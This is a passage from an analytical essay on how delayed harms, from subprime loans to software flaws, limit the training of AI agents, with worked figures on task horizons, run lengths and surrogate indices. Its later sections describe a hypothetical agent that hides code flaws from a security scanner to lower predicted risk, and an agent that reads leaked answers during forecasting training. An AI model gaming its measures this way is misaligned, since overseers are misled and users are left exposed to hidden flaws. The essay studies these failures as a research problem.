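A single boom doesn't reveal how large ρ is either, because the shock that would hit all borrowers together hasn't happened yet. Kojucharov, Martin and colleagues (2008) modeled the subprime market around this problem. In the model, investors infer from their loans' performance how much depends on each borrower and how much on a shock common to all. After low, stable default rates from 2002 to 2005, they conclude that the common part is small. When defaults surge in late 2006, they abandon that belief and the market collapses abruptly. The model shows that real investors could have made this mistake while drawing sensible conclusions from their data, though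 it doesn't prove that they reasoned this way.

Data on more loans helps if the loans come from places where house prices behaved differently. Loans in a town where prices stayed flat give some idea of how similar loans elsewhere would perform if their local boom ended.

### How rising prices hid the worse loans

Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert used such differences in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (2011). From records of about half of all subprime mortgages made by American lenders between 2001 and 2007, they estimated how a borrower's chance of falling behind on payments depended on the borrower, the terms of the loan, and later changes in local house prices and the economy. This let them compare loans from different years as if all had been through the same conditions.

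In the unadjusted figures, loans from 2006 and 2007 stood out as unusually bad. After the adjustment, Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that loan quality had worsened for six years in a row before the crisis. Fast-rising house prices had hidden the decline, especially between 2003 and 2005, because borrowers in trouble could sell their homes or refinance.

They also repeated the analysis using only the data available at the end of 2005, and the decline was already visible. Lenders could therefore have learned before the crash that their newer loans were riskier than their older ones. But lenders could not have used the adjustment to predict when house prices would fall across the country or how far, and the size of the losses depended on both.

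Some lenders seem to have known about the risk and lent anyway. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, cite evidence from the same two researchers that, well before the crisis, lenders were setting interest rates that partly allowed for more defaults on loans with small deposits.

Forecasts based on older loans could also mislead because lenders had changed how they worked. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime loans from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling more and more of their loans to investors. As sales grew, the interest rates on new loans depended increasingly on facts that a lender could easily record and pass on, such as a credit score. A statistical model fitted to the earlier loans then predicted too few defaults among later borrowers with low scores or few documents, for whom a lender's own judgement had mattered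 most. A developer who used the old model to reward an AI agent for making new loans would have scored many of the worst ones too highly.

### Did lenders check less when they could sell the loan?

Securitization pools many loans into securities that investors can buy. A lender can make a mortgage, collect a fee and pass most of the risk to investors within months. The lender's stake in the loan then mostly ends long before anyone knows whether the borrower can repay it, much as a coding agent's episode ends when the tests pass. The securitized share of subprime lending grew from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

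Lenders who expect to sell a loan may take less care over it, but comparing sold loans with kept ones can't show this, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for a point where the ease of selling changed but the borrowers did not. They used the FICO score, which ranks people by their chance of getting into trouble with debt in the next two years. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had warned lenders about borrowers with scores below 620. According to Keys and colleagues, investors turned this into a rule of thumb, so a lender could sell a loan more easily if the borrower's score was 621 than if it was 619.

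Two borrowers with nearly the same credit score are almost equally risky on paper. To tell them apart, the lender has to find out things that don't appear in the score, such as how secure their jobs are. This takes effort, and investors don't pay for it because they can't see it.

The data covered more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation, lenders had securitized more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, yet they defaulted more often. About 5% of all these loans defaulted within two years, and the rate just above 620 was higher by roughly half a percentage point to one point, or 10% to 25% of the overall rate. Loans with full documentation had a similar cutoff at 600, where the number of loans doubled but defaults did not change significantly.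 This fits the theory, because a lender with full documents has less to find out about the borrower.

Keys and colleagues also studied laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey passed in 2002 and 2003 and later repealed. The jump at 620 shrank while the laws made loans harder to sell, and returned soon after the repeals.

### The dispute over the 620 line

Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman accept that lenders checked applicants less carefully above a credit score of 620, but deny that securitization was the reason. They point out that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to examine applicants below the cutoff more closely, and that widely used lending software included the rule. A lender following the rule would reject more bad applicants at 619 than at 621, even if it planned to keep every loan.

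The original data included only loans lenders had sold, so they couldn't show whether the share sold changed at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept. In these records, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not. They argue that the evidence from the state laws is also inconclusive, because the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly and, by their estimate, had no effect on the share of loans sold.

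Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought and one for loans that private investors bought. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that 18% of the loans in their main sample had passed from one kind of owner to the other. They also found the jump in defaults among loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed. Using one lender's data, Keys and colleagues had estimated that at a credit score of 620 the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points, from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. Bubb and Kaufman thought such a small change in sales could hardly have caused such a large change in defaults.

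Neither side changed its position. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) expanded their analysis to include loans that banks had kept. They still found that securitization affected screening for subprime loans with little documentation, partly because of how quickly lenders could sell them. In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) concluded that credit score cutoffs can't be used to measure this effect.

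The objection is strong, because a cutoff that changes how lenders check every loan can't isolate the effect of selling some of them. The jump at 620 is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that selling loans did harm. Both sides agree that lenders checked less above the cutoff and that more of those loans failed. A two-year score would have detected some of that carelessness, even during the boom, but not the much larger losses that came when house prices fell.

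Contracts already made some lenders buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale, which gave those lenders a stake in the loans for slightly longer. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required lenders or the firms that securitize their loans to keep 5% of the risk. In the worked example, 5% of the average loss is only $11.50 a year, so it would take more than eight years for a lender's expected losses to exceed the $100 it earned for making and selling the loan.

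### Deferred pay and clawback

Bankers' bonuses raise the same problem, because a bank may pay a bonus for this year's profit before the loans behind it go bad. Regulators therefore make banks defer part of the bonus for several years. If a decision turns out badly in that time, the bank can cancel some or all of the unpaid part. Under a clawback, the bank can also demand back money it has already paid.

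In October 2025, Britain shortened the time for which banks must defer part of some bankers' bonuses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out the new rules in *PS21/25* (2025). They apply to "material risk takers", the staff whose work can seriously affect a bank's risks. A bank must now defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. The previous minimum was seven years for the highest-paid senior managers and five for many other staff. PRA (2025) gives the old maximum as eight years, because some managers had to wait up to another year before selling shares they had received.

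On a £1 million bonus, the bank has to defer

0.4 × 660,000 + 0.6 × 340,000 = £468,000

The new rules also let the bank pay this out gradually from the first year, whereas the most senior managers used to wait until the third. The banker would receive four yearly payments of £117,000. If a loss were discovered after three and a half years, the bank could cancel only the last payment and would have to claw back the rest.

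At least half of the whole bonus must be paid in shares or similar instruments. Deferred shares lose value when the bank does badly, even if nobody can prove which banker was at fault. This matters when prices fall generally, because nearly every loan book loses money and it is hard to tell bad judgement from bad luck.

The regulators chose four years partly by measuring how long bad decisions take to come to light. In the PRA's analysis, people discovered 70% of adverse outcomes within four years, but fewer than half within three. One bank or adviser responding to the consultation had asked for three years, arguing that most problems appear by then, which doesn't fit those figures. The PRA also wanted to make Britain more competitive and bring its rules closer to those in other countries.

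Three in ten adverse outcomes came to light after more than four years. The analysis covers "recent years", so it may also miss decisions that will cause damage only when a rare event occurs. In the worked example, the chance that prices will not fall is 48% over seven years and 66% over four. A banker who made that loan would therefore collect the whole deferred bonus about two times in three, though the bank could later claw it back.

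The PRA expects other safeguards to compensate for shorter deferral. Banks should freeze all of a person's unpaid awards while they or an outside body investigate that person, and they may cut awards from years other than the one in which the failure happened. They may also choose a longer deferral period. Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods* reports critics' warning that shorter deferral could weaken accountability unless banks enforce clawback effectively.

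Deferring bankers' pay discourages bad loans only if bankers think ahead. A banker who knows that a bad loan could cost her a bonus in three years can turn the loan down today, before anyone has lost any pay. An agent trained by the update described for the import feature learns only from rewards it has already received, so deferring its reward would not by itself make it careful any sooner.

The PRA's figures show when problems come to light, but they don't measure whether deferral makes bankers more careful. In a laboratory study that the Bank of England published in 2018, Qun Harris, Analise Mercieca, Emma Soane and Misa Tanaka found that people took less risk when poor results could reduce their bonus. The difference was no longer statistically significant once people also had to reach a performance target to get any bonus. The size of the effect may not carry over to banking, because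 a laboratory game lasts an hour or so and a banker's career is at stake for much longer.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, models rules that require banks to defer managers' pay. In the model, a moderate delay can make managers take more care over risk, but a very long one backfires because the bank redesigns the rest of the pay contract in response.

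## How long training episodes can become

Training episodes may get much longer as agents take on longer tasks. Their length depends less on what agents can do than on how long a developer can practically keep training the same model. British banks must hold back part of some bonuses for four years, because bad decisions can take years to come to light. An AI developer could also wait four years before rewarding an agent, but the model would be badly out of date by then.

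### How METR measures a task horizon

METR's tests use more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find the length of a task, METR usually pays skilled people to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has only experts' estimates. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results of roughly this form:

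p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has a better than even chance on some two-hour tasks and a worse than even chance on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

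*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

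In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long. The January update had raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" in a progress report.

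Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours, a model solves 60% of them, and b is 1. The formula then gives a horizon of 24 hours. If the model solves 70%, the horizon rises to 37 hours. Ten percentage points of 31 tasks is about three tasks, so a few lucky successes or badly written tasks could raise the estimate by half. Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

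METR updated its measurements again in November. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work.

### From 16 hours to four years of work

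If horizons keep doubling every d months, the time until they reach a target is

d × log₂(target / current horizon)

The table starts from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, and counts a work-year as 2,000 hours. It includes four work-years because security flaws last about four years on average.

| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
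| One work-month (167 hours) | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Four work-years (8,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

The starting value matters less than the doubling time. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date moves forward by one doubling time, which is four months in the middle column. The last row requires about nine more doublings, and nobody has tested whether the trend holds that far beyond the tasks METR can measure.

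These dates also apply only to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems in METR's November tests, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

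Agents also have much shorter horizons on OpenAI's own research. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

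Fitting METR's type of curve to those four success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months, which is close to METR's trend but starts from a much shorter horizon. If this trend continued, OpenAI's agents would reach a horizon of one work-year in late 2030, more than two years later than in the table's middle column.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He says the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The fitted curves are consistent with this. They put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although both values lie well outside the two to eight hours that the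 data cover. If developers need reliable agents, agents that succeed only half the time are of limited use to them, even if they are improving quickly.

### Four years of work in two months

Because the horizon measures human labour, not calendar time, a four-year task could fit into a short episode. An agent that worked around the clock at five times a person's speed would finish the task's 8,000 hours of human work in 1,600 hours, or about 67 days.

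If a developer trained an agent on that whole task and scored it at the end, training could respond to 67 days of consequences from the agent's first action, about 33 days from an action halfway through, and almost none from the last action. Splitting the work among several agents would shorten all of these periods.

A developer also does not have to train on tasks as long as the horizon. METR tests a finished model, which may have learned its skills in shorter attempts.

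### How long training attempts last now

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can learn to do long tasks from short attempts. The researchers trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which means reading a paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full task can take more than 12 hours, and the researchers call it infeasible to train on whole tasks by reinforcement learning.

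The researchers first trained the model to imitate thousands of long attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These attempts were too long for the model to process at once, so they cut them into overlapping pieces and put the paper at the start of each piece. After this training, the model took an average of 733 turns on a test task instead of 115, and worked for 8.9 hours instead of 1.5. Its average score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100. Imitation can therefore teach a model to keep working for hours without the training having to wait for a reward.

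Reinforcement learning came next. Each attempt had a time limit, and when it ran out, the training software stopped the attempt and another AI model graded whatever code existed.

| Stage of training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Liu and colleagues credit the longer limits for the improvement. But the model went through the stages in order, so it had also had more training by the six-hour stage, and the two effects can't be separated using the scores. In any case, a six-hour limit on a 12-hour task makes the incentivized episode shorter than the task. If an early mistake would ruin an experiment in the ninth hour, the episode ends before the failure can affect the grade.

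Slow attempts also waste machine time. With a fixed limit, most of the attempts stopped at the same moment, and the machines that had run them sat idle while the attempts queued for grading. Liu and colleagues kept the machines busy by starting attempts for the next round early and carrying unfinished ones over.

KLong came mostly from university researchers, and the leading AI companies can afford much longer episodes. These companies have published little about how long their training episodes last, and they have commercial reasons not to publish more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence but redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A successful method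 for training on week-long tasks would surely fit that description. Anthropic or OpenAI may already be using episodes of several days, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

### What a longer episode costs

A developer can lengthen an episode simply by raising the time limit, but the agent will not necessarily learn from the extra time. If the training software discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step, the weights on all future steps add up to

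1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Researchers call the sum of the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is 100 steps. KLong's 733 turns in 8.9 hours average about 44 seconds each, so 100 turns would last about an hour and a quarter. At that pace, an effective horizon of a year would need a γ of about 0.9999986.

Developers can avoid this problem by not discounting. Neither the update described for the import feature nor KLong's has a discount, since both apply the same advantage to every action in an attempt or part of an attempt. But the score then gives little information about which actions were responsible for it.

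Suppose an attempt consists of n actions, and each adds or subtracts one point at random. The agent also makes one choice that is worth exactly one point, such as whether to check the file names in an archive. The random actions give the total score a standard deviation of √n, which is 10 points for 100 actions. If the developer compares N attempts that include the check with N that don't, the standard error of the difference is

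√(2n / N)

To bring this down to half a point, the developer needs N = 8n attempts on each side, which is 800 if an attempt has 100 actions and 8,000 if it has 1,000. Each longer attempt also takes about ten times as much computing. Teaching the same lesson with episodes ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as much computing.

The philosopher Toby Ord has made a related argument that reinforcement learning in general extracts very little information from each unit of computing. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt took, so an agent that spends 12 hours on an attempt gets 1/360 as much information per hour as one that spends two minutes. Finer grading helps somewhat, but even a score in whole points from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits.

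Both calculations estimate the resources that long episodes require, and neither shows that such episodes are impossible. A developer with enough machines can run the 8,000 attempts in parallel. An agent may also need only a few bits of information to learn a simple habit, particularly if it has already learned from text that unchecked file names are dangerous. The argument is strongest for complicated skills that the agent has to discover by trial and error.

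An episode can also be long because the agent spends most of it waiting. An agent might write the import feature in one day and return a month later to deal with any problems. Such an episode uses little more computing than a one-day episode and adds few actions that could have affected the score. But the month is useful only if something happens in it, and no attacker will turn up in a practice copy of the program that nobody uses. To learn from the month, the developer would have to let real people use thousands of programs written by half-trained agents.

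### The longest training run worth doing

Waiting a month also uses up a month of the training run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) examines how long a run can last before a rival does better by starting later. It models a developer who wants the most capable system by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but means using worse chips and training methods.

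Suppose the efficiency of the available chips and methods grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts L years before the deadline has to use what exists at that time, which is worse by a factor of exp(−gL) than what will exist at the deadline. The useful computing it gets done is therefore proportional to

L × exp(−gL)

Adding a little to L has two effects. It lengthens the run, and it makes the starting technology slightly older. The effects cancel when 1 − gL = 0, so the best length is

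L = 1/g

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Sevilla and colleagues did this work, later updated the numbers. It estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, and that the computing a dollar buys grows by 1.35 times. That gives

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year

and a best length of 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, Epoch's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Actual training times have been growing by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch expected them to reach the limit around May 2027, though its interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

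The best length is not a hard limit. The same formula gives the useful computing in runs of other lengths:

| Length of run | Useful computing, compared with an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 94% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |
| 48 months | 6% |

A developer who wanted to catch harms that take ten or eleven months to appear could train for a year and lose only about 6% of the useful computing, but would lose 94% by waiting four years. The argument is therefore much stronger against episodes of several years than against those of several months.

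### Objections to the limit

Estimates of the best run length depend heavily on what the model includes. In the original paper, the best run lasted 3.6 years when only hardware improved, 1.2 years when algorithms improved too, and 6.5 months when budgets also grew. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying new chips during the run, which raised the figure to 10.2 months. Epoch's estimate of 8.6 months leaves out growing budgets because a company can add chips to a run that has already started. Its interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months covers errors in the growth rates but not in the choice of model.

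The model also assumes steady progress and a fixed deadline. But chips arrive in generations a year or more apart, so a developer who delays a run by three months often gets the same chips. Companies also weigh a better AI model against the sales they lose by releasing it late. Sevilla and colleagues answer that the result holds even if developers don't plan around a deadline. If many companies start runs at different times, the strongest AI model in any quarter will come from whichever run was closest to the best length. The researchers admit that their model doesn't apply to a company that rents a small share of the available chips. Such a company does best by waiting and then training on many chips at once, which makes its runs even shorter.

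The formula assumes that the chips work throughout a run. If a developer lengthens the run to wait for harms, an agent's chips can train something else during a month of waiting, so the run needs less computing than the table suggests. But the model in training still gets older, and competing models still benefit from a year of better algorithms. The developer could reduce this disadvantage by adopting new methods halfway through, or by continuing to update the model after releasing it.

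Faster progress in AI would make long runs less worthwhile. Newsroom America reports that, according to METR's study of Anthropic, AI might be doubling the company's rate of AI progress. If algorithmic progress became twice as fast everywhere, g would rise to 2.50 and the best run length would fall to 4.8 months. Agents could then do longer tasks, but developers would have less time to train them on the consequences.

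### How many times an agent can learn from its mistakes

A training run must last longer than one episode for the agent to learn from that episode, and one round of learning is rarely enough. In the first round, the agent may learn that leaving out the file-name check causes trouble. The new way it then tries to handle archives may have its own flaw, which only another round can expose. The table shows how many complete rounds fit in a run, for Epoch's central estimate and both ends of its interval.

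| Length of episode | 6.1-month run | 8.6-month run | 14.2-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 371 | 523 | 864 |
| 1 week | 26 | 37 | 61 |
| 1 month | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 6 months | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These counts are overestimates, because a language model has to learn from text before it can attempt any task. If that learning took half of an 8.6-month run, the other half would fit 18 rounds of week-long episodes, 4 rounds of month-long episodes or no half-year episodes.

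Eight rounds may be too few even to establish a good habit. KLong's update, like many others, has a clipping rule that stops rewarding an action further once it has become a certain amount more probable than when the agent took it. The usual setting is 20%. Suppose the agent checks file names in 1% of attempts, and treat the check as a single action. If its probability can rise by 20% in each round, then after eight rounds it is

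1% × 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3%

With week-long episodes, the agent would be checking file names in more than half of its attempts after 22 rounds, well before the end of the run. This estimate is rough, and behaviour can change faster because a real action consists of many words, each with its own probability. The developer could also allow bigger steps, at the risk of making training unstable.

### Starting a new batch every day

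A developer can start a new batch of attempts before the previous one finishes. With month-long episodes, it could start a new batch every day. The first results would arrive after about 30 days, and the developer could then update the model daily for the remaining 232 days of an 8.6-month run. KLong's carried-over attempts are a small version of this.

Daily batches give the agent far more experience, covering many more tasks and more kinds of accident, but the run still has room for only eight successive corrections that each build on the one before. If the update on day 30 changes how the agent handles archives, the first attempts to use the new method will finish on day 60. All the results that arrive between those days come from versions of the agent that predate the update.

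The clipping rule doesn't avoid this either. It compares the model's present behaviour with its behaviour when the attempt began, which for month-long episodes was a month ago. However many batches overlap, the rule lets the file-name check become at most 20% more common than it was a month earlier.

Old attempts can also lose influence before their results arrive. The update multiplies an action's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the agent took it. Suppose the agent once checked file names in 20% of attempts, but training on quick tests has since cut this to 2%. When the good results of checking arrive, they count for a tenth as much as they would have at the start. The developer could prevent this by slowing the rest of the training, but then the agent would learn everything else more slowly.

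If a batch of half-year episodes started every day, the first results would arrive around day 183, leaving 79 days for updates. But an attempt started after the first update would finish around day 366, more than three months after the run had ended. The developer could punish the agent for its original mistakes, but training would end before anyone knew whether the new behaviour was better.

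## Ways to score a harm before it appears

When a harm takes longer to appear than training lasts, a developer can still reward or punish the agent using evidence that is available sooner. An early measurement may predict the harm, and records of old cases may show how similar actions turned out. A simulation can cover a year of events in an afternoon. The developer can also give a provisional reward and correct it once the real outcome is known, though by then a newer model may have replaced the one that acted.

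### Early measures that predict a late outcome

Cancer researchers often measure tumour size because waiting to see who survives would take years. Tumour size is then a surrogate measure, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. The adenoma detection rate in the Polish study is likewise a surrogate for bowel cancer.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment, where researchers know who received a treatment and how the early measures came out, but not the late outcome. The other is an older set of records that contains both the early measures and the late outcome. Write S for the early measures, X for facts that the treatment can't change, such as age, and Y for the late outcome. From the older records the researchers estimate

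μ(s, x) = the average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

This is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in the experiment. If chance decided who got the treatment, its estimated effect on Y is

(average μ with the treatment) − (average μ without it)

Suppose a job-training course raises first-year employment by 4 percentage points and first-year earnings by $500. In the older records, each extra point of first-year employment goes with 0.5 points of later employment, and each extra $100 of first-year earnings goes with another 0.2 points of later employment. The predicted long-term effect on employment is 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 3 points.

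The method needs a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, as well as two strong assumptions. Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures, so two people with the same S and X have the same prospects whether or not they took the course. Comparability means that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data. A writer on the World Bank's Development Impact blog doubts that this would hold if researchers ran a job-training experiment in Guatemala and took their older records from Mexico. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test the assumptions with data of this kind, because neither set records both the treatment and the late outcome for the same person.

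The method was tested on a Californian job-training programme because the programme's real results were already available. The test left out the late outcomes for Riverside and, for Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, the record of who had received the training. Six quarters of early data were enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years closely. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the real outcomes. Matching that precision with the real outcomes would take about 2.4 times as many people. The estimate is more precise because it leaves out the chance events of the later years.

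Eighteen months is longer than a training run should last, even at the top of Epoch AI's interval (14.2 months), but some outcomes can be estimated sooner. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on a company's actual revenue over 18 months.

Riverside was a favourable case because the other places ran the same programme in the same state, and early employment is similar to late employment. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method against nine long-run randomised trials in development economics and found that its estimates tended to be too low. An index that missed part of a harm in the same way would make the penalty too small. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a "library" of indices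 that have matched long-term results in several studies. For technical debt, a first entry might be the link He and colleagues estimated between complexity and a project's later output, but their estimate covers only the following month.

Companies often use a cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, reports that people also use the term "surrogate index" for any formula that turns early results into a long-run estimate. The simplest such formula multiplies the early result by a conversion factor. That would not work for the billing shortcut, because multiplying an early saving by a positive factor can't produce a later loss.

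### When the agent learns to change the measure

In the job-training test, nobody had designed the course to raise the index. But training an agent on an index reinforces any behaviour that raises it, whether or not that behaviour improves the outcome.

Suppose a developer has old records of program modules, half of which set off a security scanner. Within four years, attackers broke into 10% of the flagged modules and 2% of the others. A new agent writes similar code, so its predicted risk is

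0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

and its real risk is the same. The developer now rewards it for a low predicted risk. The agent can get rid of a warning by repairing the flaw, which lowers the real risk to 2%, or by rearranging the code until the scanner no longer recognises the pattern, which leaves the risk at 10%. Both earn the same reward. If the trained agent rearranges the code in three cases out of four, no module sets off the scanner any more, and the predicted risk is 2%. The real risk is

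0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10%) = 5%

Training has cut the predicted risk by four percentage points but the real risk by only one. The surrogacy assumption held before training but fails afterwards, because an unflagged module now has a 5% chance of a break-in instead of 2%. The developer cannot detect this from the scanner's results and would have to wait years for the break-ins.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If people who click on informative advertisements often buy the product, clicks predict sales. But someone who chooses advertisements by their clicks will end up with clickbait, which sells nothing. They suggest adding a second measure, such as the time people spend on the seller's website. For the modules, a developer could add the replayed attacks that Wu and colleagues used. A flaw that the agent had merely hidden from the scanner would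 then show up if one of the attacks exploited it. Each new measure removes some ways to cheat, but training will then favour whatever ways are left.

There is some evidence that a good index withstands modest optimisation. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a policy based on the index detectably beat the company's existing practice, while a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not. But the researchers chose a policy only once, whereas a training run updates the agent many times against the same score, giving it far more chances to find where the score and the long-term outcome differ.

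A surrogate can improve while the long-term outcome it is meant to predict gets worse. Loyal customers use a service more and keep it longer, so in old data heavy use goes with long subscriptions. A change that increases use without making anyone more loyal may drive customers away while an index based on that data predicts they will stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this problem, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

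### Learning from cases that have already ended

Developers can use old cases in which the harm has already appeared. A developer can take a project as it stood just before somebody introduced a known flaw, give the agent the same job, and run the attack that people discovered years later. Tasks like those of Wu and colleagues could be used for training as well as testing, with a reward based on what people learned over years, even though the episode might last only an hour.

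Several recent projects have trained models in this way on forecasting questions. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, thousands of questions have already resolved. The model states a probability p that the event will happen, and the training software compares it with the result z, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The reward is

R = −(p − z)²

the negative of a common accuracy measure called the Brier score. If the event's true probability is q, the average reward works out at

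−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

which is highest when p equals q. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecast of 30% earns −0.21 on average and a forecast of 0% earns −0.30, so overconfidence costs the model reward.

According to *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this reward on more than 110,000 resolved events and made a 14-billion-parameter model substantially more accurate. *FutureWorld* also describes a 2026 project in which Jeen and colleagues trained a much larger model on about 10,000 questions, with notable gains. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports better accuracy and better calibration, meaning, for example, that events given a 70% probability happen closer to 70% of the time.

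In the first two projects, the developers gathered the background information beforehand, so the models learned to weigh evidence but not to look for it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the agent search the web during training, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. On 265 test questions, their small model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, where lower is better, compared with 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is too small to show that the small model forecasts better. But the small model cost only about 5% as much to run as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a leading model a year earlier.

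The main technical difficulty is keeping the answer away from the agent. If a search turns up an article from after the event, the agent earns its reward by reading the result. Afifi and colleagues used several layers of filters to restrict searches to material published before each question's cutoff. Old code has the same problem. An agent rewriting part of a famous program from 2012 may already have read about the flaw and its repair. A good score then shows that the agent remembers the flaw, and it may be no more careful with new code.

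### What the records leave out

A resolved forecasting question has the same answer whatever the agent predicts. With code, the record only shows what happened to the original programmer's version, and the agent will write a different one. The developer can replay the old attack against the new code, but if the agent's design has a flaw of its own, there may be no recorded attack that exposes it. Records of old loans similarly misled forecasters after lenders changed how they chose borrowers.

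Records of recent code also contain many mistakes, because some flaws are still hidden. Suppose 10% of code changes introduce a flaw, and people take four years on average to find each one. The table shows how far a developer can trust a record that lists a change as sound.

| Age of the code change | Flaws found so far | "Sound" changes that hide a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 8.0% |
| 2 years | 39% | 6.3% |
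| 4 years | 63% | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 92% | 0.9% |

A change labeled "sound" after one year is only slightly less likely to have a flaw than a change picked at random, since 10% of all changes had a flaw from the start. A developer who wants accurate labels needs old code, but old code uses older tools and was written to guard against older attacks. Code from the past two years, much of it written by agents, more closely resembles what the new agent will write, but its labels are the least reliable.

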